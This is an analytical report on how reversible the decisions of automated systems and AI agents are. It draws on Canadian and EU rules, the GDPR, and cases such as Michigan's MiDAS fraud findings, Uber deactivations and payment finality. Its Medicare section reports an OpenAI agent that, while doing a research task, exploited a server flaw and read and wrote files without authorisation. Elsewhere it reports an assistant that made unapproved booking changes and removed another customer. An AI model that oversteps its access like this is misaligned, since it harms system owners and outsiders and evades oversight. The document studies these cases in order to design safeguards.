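The 2026 guidance, like the earlier version, tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. It has the opposite effect for risk questions, because a department that doesn't know whether its decisions can be undone will record them as reversible.

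Suppose a department chooses the lowest option for both reversibility and duration and scores 83 out of 169, which is 49%, or Level II. If the impacts later turn out to be irreversible and perpetual, and the estimated weights still apply, the correct score is 89, which is 53%, or Level III.

The rule has some merit at the start of a project. Departments first complete the assessment early in the design phase, when many answers are still unknown, and assuming the worst could give almost every new project a high level. They must complete it again before the system goes into use, when they should know more, but the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat applies the same rule then. In the second round, it would be safer to score an unknown answer as the worst plausible one, or to postpone the launch until the answer is known.

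### Article 7 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives reversibility a different role. The Act sets extra requirements, including risk management and human oversight, for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, such as employment, education and access to essential services. Article 7 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, add or modify uses on that list.

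The European Commission can add a use to the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses only if it falls within one of the list's eight areas and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as the uses already listed. To compare the risks, the Commission must consider eleven criteria, including how far an outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means available (Article 7(2), point (i)). It must consider the same criteria before removing a use from the list. Companies don't apply Article 7 to their own products, and passing its tests wouldn't exempt a system already on the list.

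Point (i) also bars the Commission from treating an outcome as easily corrigible or reversible if it has an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission's 2021 proposal had a similar restriction for health and safety only, and the final Act extended it to fundamental rights.

The article doesn't give a reason for the restriction. Without it, a supplier of recruitment software could argue that discrimination is easy to reverse because an employer can reopen the application with one click, even though the applicant may already have lost the job to someone else. The restriction stops the Commission from treating an easy technical correction as evidence that the harm is easy to undo.

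The restriction is a legal presumption, not a finding that all such harm lasts. A brief breach of someone's rights may in fact do little lasting harm. The presumption also makes point (i) less useful for comparing candidates, because the Commission considers adding a use only when it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, and point (i) treats all harm of that kind as not easily reversible. Point (i) mainly prevents anyone from excusing such harm on the grounds that it is easy to undo.

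The Act also treats compensation separately. Under point (k), the Commission considers whether existing EU law gives people effective redress, excluding claims for damages. IRCC, by contrast, called the impacts reversible because people had the right to re-apply and to go to court. Under Article 7, those remedies could count as redress, but they wouldn't make an adverse impact on fundamental rights easy to reverse.

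Several other criteria resemble the five signals, though none is an exact match.

| Signal | Nearest criteria in Article 7(2) | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Externality | (f): how severe the harm could be and how many people it could affect | Says nothing of regulators or business partners |
| Status change | (g) and (h): whether people depend on the outcome or are in a weak position | Concerns people's situation before the decision more than the change it makes |
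| Financial commitment | None | Economic circumstances appear only as a source of vulnerability |
| Cascade | (b): how widely people use the system | Wide use can multiply harm without any chain reaction |
| Latency | (d): how autonomously the system acts and whether a human can override it | Doesn't ask how much time the human has |

The overlap gives some support for considering outsiders, people's standing and the chance to intervene. It gives almost none for the money and cascade signals, partly because the Act protects people's health, safety and rights, while a firm also wants to avoid paying the wrong supplier.

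### Lists and tests

Canada calculates a level from questions that every department answers, while the EU mostly relies on a list, Annex III. The two methods can give very different results for the same system. Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Employment Insurance model, which closes recalculations of unemployment benefits, would probably fall under that entry, yet Canada scored it at the lowest level.

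The two methods also differ over the work-permit tools, but this time Canada's is broader. IRCC reported that the tools used no machine learning and followed rules written by its staff. The AI Act would probably not apply to the tools, because it doesn't treat software that only carries out rules set by people as AI. Canada's directive covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement.

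The argument for a test is that a use can be harmful even if lawmakers didn't anticipate it. An agent that pays suppliers isn't on the EU list, however hard its payments are to recover. The entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so it doesn't cover a bank's agent that freezes accounts on suspicion of fraud, even if a customer misses a rent payment as a result. The Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas, so a new area needs new legislation. A test could cover all of these cases as soon as they arise. The EU already uses one in its data protection law, the GDPR, where Article 22 covers solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

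With a list, however, a company knows before it builds anything whether the extra duties will apply. Two companies with the same product should get the same answer, and a regulator can check that answer without reconstructing how someone estimated the harm. A test gives more discretion to whoever completes it, often the organisation that wants to use the system. In the Employment Insurance assessment, for example, one answer given without a relevant reason helped keep the system at Level I.

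It isn't always clear whether the EU list covers a decision, such as an online marketplace's suspension of a seller. One of the eight areas is called employment, workers' management and access to self-employment, but the specific uses under it concern recruitment and work-related relationships. A seller who depends on the marketplace for a living might argue that this area covers the suspension, but a large company would have a much weaker case. The Act also requires the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples of what is and isn't high-risk, which suggests that the list needs explanation.

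Under Article 6(3) of the Act, a listed system isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human's assessment. A supplier that relies on this exception must document its reasoning, and the exception is never available for systems that profile people. Regulators can't use this test to impose the high-risk duties on an unlisted system, even if it does lasting harm.

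There is a good case for accepting that gap in legal duties backed by fines, because companies need to know what the law requires of them. A firm's own approval gates don't raise the same problem. If a manager requires consent for a new kind of payment, the firm pays for the extra review and can drop the requirement next month if the review proves useless. The firm can therefore keep a short list of actions that always need approval and test everything else, without waiting for anyone to amend an annex.

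## Case reports: effects on outsiders and the interest of regulators

A firm that keeps a short list of actions that always need approval will have to decide whether to include messages to customers. The externality signal suggests that it should, but a support agent may send thousands of messages a day, and most would do little harm even if they contained a mistake.

### Why a firm can't take information back

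If a support agent emails one customer's invoice to another, the firm can ask the recipient to delete the email. The recipient may ignore the request, and even one who agrees has already read the invoice and may have forwarded it.

Copying also leaves the firm unsure how much harm remains. 302.ai, a company that gives businesses access to many chatbots through one service, left 17.6 million files in an online store that anyone could open. According to Cybernews' *AI aggregator leak exposed sex doll support chats and 18 million files*, the files included more than 144,000 chat logs, some from a manufacturer's customer support chatbot. The files went offline after the outlet's researchers contacted the company. The researchers had no evidence that criminals had downloaded anything, but noted that others could have found the files as they did. Closing the store prevented new copies but did not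 remove any that already existed. A copy may even be used to train another AI model, and Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, warns that the information could then be difficult to remove or correct, Tabla reports.

Recipients may also act on what they receive. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* describes how the two chatbots gave a Spanish man's number to customers of pharmacies and other businesses. He received at least eight unwanted contacts in three months. Correcting the chatbots' answers would stop them from giving the number to new customers, but anyone who had saved it would still have it.

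Sometimes only an outsider can undo what an automated system has done. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber intelligence agency, issued a notice about an AI assistant that had made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to get classes for its user. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back. The gym could presumably have restored the customer's place, but only after learning what had happened.

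### Intended, accidental and public disclosure

How well a correction works depends largely on whether the firm knows who received the information. In an intended disclosure, the firm meant to give that information to that person, for example when an agent sends a customer a delivery date. If the date is wrong, the agent can send the right one to the same address, and the customer has a reason to read it. Little harm remains unless the customer has already relied on the date or the law holds the firm to it.

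In an accidental disclosure, information reaches someone who should not have it. A correction doesn't help, because the information may be accurate. The most useful step is often to warn the people the information is about, so that they can watch for fraud or change a password.

A public statement has no list of recipients. If an agent wrongly writes on a bakery's website that a cake contains no nuts, the bakery can correct the page within the hour, but it can't find everyone who read it. Most people who see the correction will be those who visit the page later.

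In April 2026, the Singapore food company Bee Cheng Hiang accidentally disclosed customers' email addresses to a large but known group. An employee had asked an AI tool to write a program that would send a marketing email to a list of customers in batches, but didn't tell it to hide the recipients from one another. According to The Straits Times' *Bee Cheng Hiang customers’ e-mail addresses exposed*, the program emailed 1,000 customers at a time with every address visible, and exposed more than 95,000 addresses. If every batch was full, each customer could see 999 other addresses, for a total of about 95 million disclosures.

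The AI tool only wrote the program, so this wasn't a case of an agent acting alone. The PDPC attributed the breach to human error rather than a malfunction of the tool. The employee had run a test but checked only the activity logs, not the test email. If someone had opened an email from the first batch before the program sent the second, the company would have exposed about 1,000 addresses instead of 95,000.

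### Duties that outlast the repair

After discovering the error, Bee Cheng Hiang stopped the emails, corrected the program and notified the affected customers. The PDPC, which learned of the breach two days after the emails went out, found no evidence that anyone had misused the addresses. Even so, the case stayed open for another four months, until the PDPC accepted the company's undertaking to improve its data protection. The company must now arrange an independent technical review of AI-written code that involves personal data.

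The interest of regulators is therefore a separate test from the effect on outsiders. An action meets this test if it could trigger a legal deadline or a duty to notify that the firm can't cancel by repairing the damage. *Public AI App Data Exposure* (Jungco, 2026) likewise treats containing the risk and assessing notification duties as separate tasks for a company whose data has reached a public AI app.

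The best-known notification deadline is in Article 33 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A firm that becomes aware of a personal data breach must notify the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours. If it takes longer, it must explain why. It can send the details in stages, so it doesn't have to finish its investigation first. A firm doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, but it must still keep a record of it.

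Under the GDPR, the accidental loss of personal data can be a breach even if nobody outside the firm sees the data. Suppose an agent deletes a clinic's patient records and the clinic restores all of them from a backup the next day. If a doctor had to postpone treatment in the meantime, the clinic would probably still have to report the breach.

A firm must also tell the people affected by a breach when the risk to them is high, but Article 34 lifts this duty if the firm has since made sure that the high risk is no longer likely to materialise. Article 33 has no such exception to the duty to notify the regulator, although quick containment may help a firm show that the breach was unlikely to create a risk in the first place.

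Such duties also differ from place to place. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose incidents in which its agents had misbehaved, but that the EU's AI Act might. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about one such incident, the hijacking of a German wiki.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the first public account, reported in SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model and had asked it to research public spending on medicine.

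Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from government emails and text messages that a minister later released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a flaw that let it run instructions on the portal's server without an account or password. According to OpenAI's email to the government, the agent read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, or that it had deleted anything. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson described the information as aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

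| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (still 18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in an inbox for tips from the public | 84 |
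| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces it | 97 |

No 72-hour notification deadline applied. If one had started on 12 August, it would have expired on 15 August, almost four weeks before OpenAI sent its email. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic later acknowledged that they could choose whether to notify Australia, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The GDPR's 72-hour rule would not have helped even if the portal had been in Europe, since OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached personal data.

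OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, began with an apology at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he said the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone. *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age) reports that he agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Asked why OpenAI hadn't gone straight to ministers, he said that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and had looked for technical contacts. *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* (KBC) adds that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, and that it had reported a more recent hack to the state of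 New South Wales within 48 hours.

The agent's reading of the files was irreversible, but it seems to have done little harm. The delay was potentially worse, because the flaw stayed open for 88 days and anyone else who found it could have used it. Services Australia could not repair a flaw it didn't know about, so OpenAI's email was part of the repair as well as a formality.

### Regulators' interest and actual harm

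On 18 September, staff described the incident to their minister as "low impact" and without regulatory implications. Less than eight weeks later, Albanese said that the government would require AI companies to report such incidents and would set up an AI regulator able to impose significant penalties. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the review behind the announcement, which recommended only that the government "consider" a mandatory reporting scheme. Managers may be no better than the minister's staff at predicting whether a regulator will take an interest in an action.

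The government reacted strongly because the case was new, because OpenAI took so long to report it, and probably because Australians care a great deal about Medicare. The amount of harm doesn't explain the reaction. The Medicare incident exposed no known personal details, and the deputy prime minister called its impact "relatively minor". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists earlier Australian breaches, including one at the insurer Medibank that compromised the personal and health claims data of about 9.7 million people. In August 2026 the energy company Origin said that a breach had exposed the card and bank details of around 900,000 customers. The government's reasons are sensible grounds for new rules, but they are weak evidence of how much harm this agent did, and an approval gate would not have made OpenAI report the breach any sooner.

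A decision can also harm an outsider without creating a duty to notify a regulator. If a purchasing agent sends one supplier's confidential prices to a competitor, the supplier may lose its largest contract. The price list contains no personal data, so the GDPR's notification rule doesn't apply. A firm that checked only for reporting duties would let the agent send the prices.

Regulators' interest is therefore a better guide to how much an action may harm the firm than to how much it may harm the people affected. A firm has good reason to track both, but focusing on the first can easily lead it to neglect the second. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) summarizes a workshop whose participants expected online shops to limit agents according to the shops' own liability. A firm that sets its approval gates the same way will protect outsiders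 only where the law makes it pay for harming them.

### Grading messages

One weakness of the externality signal is that nearly every customer message triggers it. If an agent sends 2,000 messages a day and each takes a minute to review, reviewing them all would take more than 33 hours of work a day. Reviewers would probably soon approve messages without reading them.

The rule for when a check is worth its cost gives a way to choose. Suppose a check costs $1 and one message in a thousand goes to the wrong person. If a misdirected delivery notice does $20 of harm, the expected loss is two cents, so the firm should skip the check. If a misdirected medical report does $5,000 of harm, the expected loss is $5, and the check is worthwhile. The firm therefore has to grade messages by content and audience. One possible grading is this:

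| Content | One known recipient | Many recipients | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Send | Check the address fields automatically and send a small batch first | Have a person check any claim about safety or price |
| Personal or confidential | Check automatically that the recipient is entitled to it | Wait for approval | Wait for approval |

The mistake in the Bee Cheng Hiang email was in the address field. The content was routine, so a reviewer who read only the text would have approved it. The company has since promised to install an automatic block on bulk emails that show several addresses in one field, and two employees now check each bulk email. The block costs almost nothing per message and would have caught this mistake.

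Grading outgoing messages would not have stopped the OpenAI agent, because its task was to look up information, not to send any. A firm might class web research as read-only and let an agent do it without approval, but this agent's requests left a file on another organisation's server. Albanese said that the agent had found a way around the portal's blocks. A company that lets an agent research the open web could therefore have it stop and ask a person whenever an outside system refuses access.

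## Case reports: changes to a person's status

Suppose a lender's agent matches a borrower's payment to the wrong account and marks her as in default. An employee notices six weeks later and corrects the lender's own record. By then the lender has reported the default to a credit agency, and a landlord who checked her credit has let the flat to someone else. The borrower has also spent several evenings collecting bank statements to prove that she paid.

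The lender's correction doesn't undo any of this. She has lost the flat. The credit agency and its customers hold their own copies of the entry, and each has to receive the correction and act on it. The entry also put the burden of proof on her, because people who saw it assumed she had defaulted until she showed otherwise.

Court records and official reviews document the same process in detail at Michigan's unemployment agency. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency let software decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. The software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), followed fixed rules, and a federal judge called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". But the agency could use it to accuse someone of fraud and start collecting money from them without any employee looking at the case.

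### How MiDAS found fraud

*Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes the steps. When MiDAS found a mismatch between an employer's wage records and a person's claim, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they used an online account and 14 if they dealt with the agency by post. If no answer arrived in time, the rules required a finding that the claimant had knowingly misled the agency.

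The software had no way of determining intent. Claimants who answered could still be found to have committed intentional fraud, since some of the multiple-choice answers led to that finding even if the claimant wrote that she hadn't meant to give false information.

The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent the claimant a demand for payment and sent the tax authorities a request for the claimant's tax refund. If the refund didn't cover the debt, the agency took money from the person's wages. Many people learned of the finding only after the appeal deadline because notification was faulty.

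The consulting firm CSG had advised the agency to have examiners review decisions recommended by the software. An examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval. This would have been a weak approval gate because agreeing with the software would have been less work than correcting it. The agency automated many of the decisions despite CSG's advice.

### One finding, from notice to repayment

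Grant Bauserman collected unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. The table lists the events of his case as the Michigan Supreme Court described them in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). For that ruling, the judges accepted the claimants' allegations as true.

| Date | Event | Days since the finding |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2014 | The agency tells Bauserman that he misled it and owes $19,910 | 0 |
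| 16 June 2015 | The agency takes his tax refund, although he protested in time | 195 |
| 9 September 2015 | He sues the agency | 280 |
| 30 September 2015 | The agency declares its findings "null and void" | 301 |
| 26 July 2022 | The court rules that he can seek damages | 2,792 |

Bauserman used the appeal process correctly, and the agency eventually agreed that he had been entitled to his benefits. But his protest didn't stop the collection. A hearing office had sent the case back to the agency, which took his refund before looking at his evidence. The agency later returned everything it had wrongly taken, but he had gone without his refund for at least three and a half months, and he was still in court over damages seven years later.

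Patti Jo Cahoo's case shows that such a finding can affect a person's credit report and bankruptcy case. In May 2015 the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. She discovered the full amount on her credit report, and filed for bankruptcy in September 2016. In January 2017 the agency asked the bankruptcy court not to cancel the debt, because of the alleged fraud. About a month later, and 20 months after the first decision, she received a new decision on the fraud finding. Her case is less clear-cut than Bauserman's. She said she hadn't known about the finding, but she admitted to deleting emails from the agency, and her testimony suggested that she knew about part of the debt.

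Other departments of the agency also relied, without checking, on findings that the software had made overnight because a questionnaire went unanswered. In a 2021 opinion in the same case, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the judge summarized testimony from the managers. The head of collections said that her unit never decided whether a claim was fraudulent and that she had no power to stop collection. When callers questioned a finding, her staff told them to hang up and call another number. The bankruptcy unit sent files to the state's lawyers but had no procedure for checking whether a finding was valid.

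### How many findings the state reversed

The agency's director switched off the automated fraud decisions in August 2015, after employees warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. That November the US Department of Labor formally found that the practice violated federal rules. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

Two years after the shutdown, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gave the results of a review of all the fraud penalties that people hadn't appealed. The overall reversal rate comes from *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017), a report by the public broadcaster WKAR.

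| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | 70% |

A higher error rate of 93% often appears in accounts of MiDAS. It comes from an earlier, smaller review in which the state reversed 20,965 of 22,427 findings, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

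A reversal didn't always mean that the person owed nothing. According to the agency, most of the people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but hadn't intended to commit fraud. In those cases the software had correctly detected a mismatch but wrongly labeled it fraud, and the penalty depended entirely on that label.

The agency reversed 44% of the findings that an investigator had handled, about half the rate for findings that no investigator had handled. The investigators may not be the reason for the difference, since the agency may have referred different kinds of cases to them. Either way, the 44% rate is far too high to conclude that adding a person solved the problem.

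In August 2017 the agency was still refunding more than $20.8 million, so anyone who had lost money in early 2014 had waited over three years. It owed refunds in only 13% of the reversed cases, according to its interim report that May, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017). In many of the others, it hadn't yet collected any of the penalty.

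Accounts differ on whether the refunds were complete. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer for the claimants, told Michigan Public (2019), a radio network, that nobody had received a full refund. She also listed harms that a refund couldn't repair, including bankruptcies and guilty pleas by people who had committed no crime. Michigan Public (2022) later reported that the state had paid back the money it took but had fought paying anything more. In October 2022 the state agreed to settle Bauserman's case for $20 million. Divided equally among the roughly 40,000 people MiDAS had wrongly accused, that would be $500 each before legal fees.

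A federal appeals court took a more favourable view of the agency's procedures in 2023, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (published on FindLaw). Only four claimants, including Cahoo, were left in the case. The court noted that the agency had sent each of them a questionnaire and notices, that they could have appealed at several levels, and that they lost money only months or years after the finding. It gave two officials immunity without deciding whether the forms met constitutional standards. These claimants formally had a long correction window, but that is of little use to someone who doesn't know about the finding.

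### What carries over to firms

Michigan's agency had powers that companies lack, such as taking a person's tax refund, so a wrongful entry by a firm will often do less direct financial damage. The constitutional right to due process also binds governments rather than ordinary firms.

However, a firm could make many of the same mistakes without state power. The agency treated silence as an admission and sent notices to online accounts that people had stopped using. An insurer's agent would repeat both mistakes if it cancelled a policy because the customer hadn't answered a message in the insurer's app. A firm can also pass a label such as "fraud" to employees who have no authority to question it. The claimants in Michigan could at least take their case to a judge outside the agency, whereas a firm's customers may have only its own support desk.

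A firm can make a status change easier to undo by delaying its consequences. For example, an agent could mark an account as "under review" and wait to report a default until the customer has had a chance to object and an employee has looked at any objection. If the agent is wrong, the firm has to correct only one record, and the customer hasn't lost a loan or a flat because of the mistake.

### The test in Article 22

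Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), an academic law site, this right applies only to a decision that is about an individual, rests solely on automated processing, and has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights, for example by ending a contract or an entitlement to benefits. The GDPR also covers decisions with "similarly significant" effects, and its preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. In both cases the applicant may lose only a chance at something they never had, so the category covers more than formal changes of status.

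Article 22 applies based on how severely a decision affects a person, whether or not the decision can be undone. If a bank's software refuses a loan and an employee approves it an hour later, Article 22 still covers the refusal, even though almost no harm remains.

The right has exceptions. A firm may automate a significant decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

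The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. Firms may now generally make significant decisions by software alone, without having to fit one of Article 22's exceptions. They must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision came from profiling. The UK now restricts automated decisions less beforehand and relies more on people challenging them afterwards.

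### Uber and meaningful human involvement

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on how much a person has to contribute before a decision stops being solely automated. Uber had told several drivers that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud. According to the case summary in WageIndicator's *April 2023*, nobody at Uber spoke to the drivers or heard their side, and they lost a significant amount of income. Uber had called the deactivations final, with no possibility of reactivation, according to *Uber judgment* by the law firm BDK Advokati.

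Uber argued that employees in Kraków had investigated each case after the software signalled possible fraud. A lower court had accepted this in 2021 because the drivers hadn't contested it, as EU Law Analysis (2021) explains. The appeal judges wanted evidence, and found that Uber hadn't shown the employees' work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". They therefore found that the deactivations were solely automated. The judges had no examples of the team talking to a driver after a temporary block and using that conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

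So a firm with a review team also needs records of what the reviewers looked at and how often they changed the outcome. Such records can also contradict what a firm believes about its own process. In Michigan, an agency witness said that an examiner had made the fraud findings against a claimant, Kristen Mendyk. But in the file, the word "batch", which marked automatic steps, appeared beside stages passed within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

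The drivers won their appeal but didn't quickly get the data they needed to contest the fraud claim. The court ordered Uber to hand over the data behind the deactivations and rejected its argument about trade secrets. Six months later, in October 2023, a court found that Uber still hadn't complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a record kept by an EU agency.

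In a separate decision in April 2021, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reactivate another group of drivers within a week (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). Reactivation lets drivers work again but doesn't restore the fares they missed while deactivated.

### SCHUFA and the status that someone else acts on

SCHUFA is a German company that gives banks and other businesses a score for how likely a person is to repay a loan. A woman whom the court documents call OQ couldn't get a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but wouldn't disclose the weight of each factor. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

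The EU Court of Justice's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) describes a gap in the law that a German court saw when considering her case. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its reasoning, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't have the information. The Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023 by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when a bank draws strongly on it to decide about a loan. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

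A firm whose agent only produces scores or warnings therefore can't assume that it has left the decision to someone else. If its customers nearly always follow the scores, a wrong score starts to have effects as soon as the agent sends it. The bank's employee may be able to override the score, but that helps little if they almost never do.

SCHUFA also kept copies of public register entries about people whose remaining debts a court had cancelled, even after the register had deleted the originals. SCL's *CJEU rules that two data processing practices by credit information agencies* (2023) reports that the judges found this contrary to the GDPR. Until someone challenged the practice, these people could still look like a bad risk to a bank after the official entry was gone.

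### Do appeals make a status change reversible?

One could argue that these cases make status changes look more permanent than they are. A status is only an entry in a record, and most organisations that can ban or dismiss someone allow appeals. If appeals work, a firm could let its agent act and correct the few mistakes afterwards.

Appeals in Michigan often succeeded. The state auditor found that judges upheld the unemployment agency in only 8% of the fraud cases that reached them and reversed, changed, dismissed or sent back the rest, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

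But few people appealed. The agency counted 4,955 cases from the MiDAS period that ended through appeals and 62,784 in which the person hadn't appealed. If those two groups cover all the cases, about 7% went to appeal. The state later reversed 70% of the findings that people hadn't appealed, or roughly 44,000, so most of those people had good grounds to appeal. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have accounted for only about a tenth of all reversals.

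Michigan's poor notices probably kept the number of appeals down, so 7% isn't a good estimate for a company that informs people properly. But the case does show that a high success rate on appeal is a poor measure of how many mistakes the process catches. A firm that wants to rely on appeals should count only the share of wrongly treated people who are likely to appeal and win. In the earlier example of a new supplier, an exit clause had to work in about 93% of bad cases to replace a check.

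Appeals also take time. According to the FOX 17 report, Michigan had a backlog of more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. Bauserman waited ten months for a correction. Teddy Broe, another claimant in his lawsuit, waited almost 16 months, partly because the agency had sent its notices to an online account he no longer used and then rejected his appeal as too late. These are individual cases, not averages. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and more than five years passed before the Court of Justice interpreted the law. Her case then had to go back to the German court.

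A successful appeal also doesn't correct the rule that caused the mistake. Government Technology reports that in April 2014 a judge threw out a fraud finding against Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, and blamed a glitch in MiDAS. The agency kept making automated decisions for another 16 months. A firm could make each successful appeal much more useful by looking for everyone else to whom its agent has applied the same rule.

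### What the signal catches and what it misses

The status signal would have flagged the fraud findings in Michigan and the deactivations at Uber, because both changed how an organization classified people in its records. It also flags many harmless changes, such as moving a customer from a basic plan to a premium one. A manager can tell the harmful changes from the harmless ones by asking who else will see the new status and what the person could lose before anyone corrects it.

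The signal is worse at catching decisions that don't formally change a person's status. Suppose a recruitment agent ranks an applicant 60th out of 200 and the employer interviews the top ten. Nobody has dismissed or banned the applicant, and there may be no record of a rejection. If 30 employers use the same software, she could go a year without an interview and never receive a decision she could appeal.

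The Amsterdam court decided a similar case on the same day as the Uber case. WageIndicator reports that drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, had asked for information about their "fraud probability score" and "earning profile". The court treated the fraud scores and the software's allocation of rides as automated decisions, even though neither formally removes a driver from the platform. A firm that looks only for bans and dismissals would therefore miss some decisions that the law can cover.

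A firm could add a second question to the signal, asking whether anyone will use a score or ranking to decide what a person gets. But an approval gate for each ranking wouldn't help much, because a reviewer who sees one applicant in 60th place can't tell that the same thing has happened to her 29 times before. The software supplier could instead list each month the applicants its software has repeatedly ranked too low for an interview, and have someone read a sample of their applications.

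## Case reports: money, contracts and promises

Recovering a payment usually requires the recipient's cooperation, and the recipient may have a legal right to refuse. This can make a payment hard to reverse, even though money should be easier to give back than a lost job or flat because one dollar is as good as another. In August 2020 Citibank accidentally sent a group of lenders about $894 million. The lenders returned less than half when the bank asked, and the bank spent two years in court over the rest.

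A firm could easily turn the financial commitment signal into a spending limit, for example by letting an agent pay up to $500 without approval. This caps the firm's loss on any one payment, but it doesn't account for how much of the money the firm could get back.

### Who can reverse a payment

A payment is final once the payer no longer has a right to take it back. How soon this happens depends on the payment system. The table gives the main US rules. They come from the Truth in Lending Act for credit cards, the Nacha network's rules for ordinary bank transfers, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code for wires, and the operating rules of the instant-payment services FedNow and RTP.

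| Method | Who can reverse it | Grounds | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | The card issuer, after the customer disputes the charge | Unauthorized charge, wrong amount, or goods that didn't arrive or weren't as agreed | 60 days from the statement for most billing errors |
| Ordinary bank transfer | The sender's side, through the network | Duplicate, or wrong amount, date or recipient | Five banking days after settlement |
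| Wire transfer | The recipient's bank, if it agrees | Unauthorized order, duplicate, wrong recipient or overpayment | No fixed period, but the recipient may move the money at once |
| Instant payment | In practice, the recipient | The sender's bank can ask for a return but can't insist | None, because there is no right to a return |
| Blockchain transfer | The recipient, by making a new transfer | None | None |

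The card rules mainly protect consumers, so a firm that pays by card relies more on its contract and the card network's own rules. There are also exceptions at the bottom of the table. For example, the issuers of some stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar) can freeze them.

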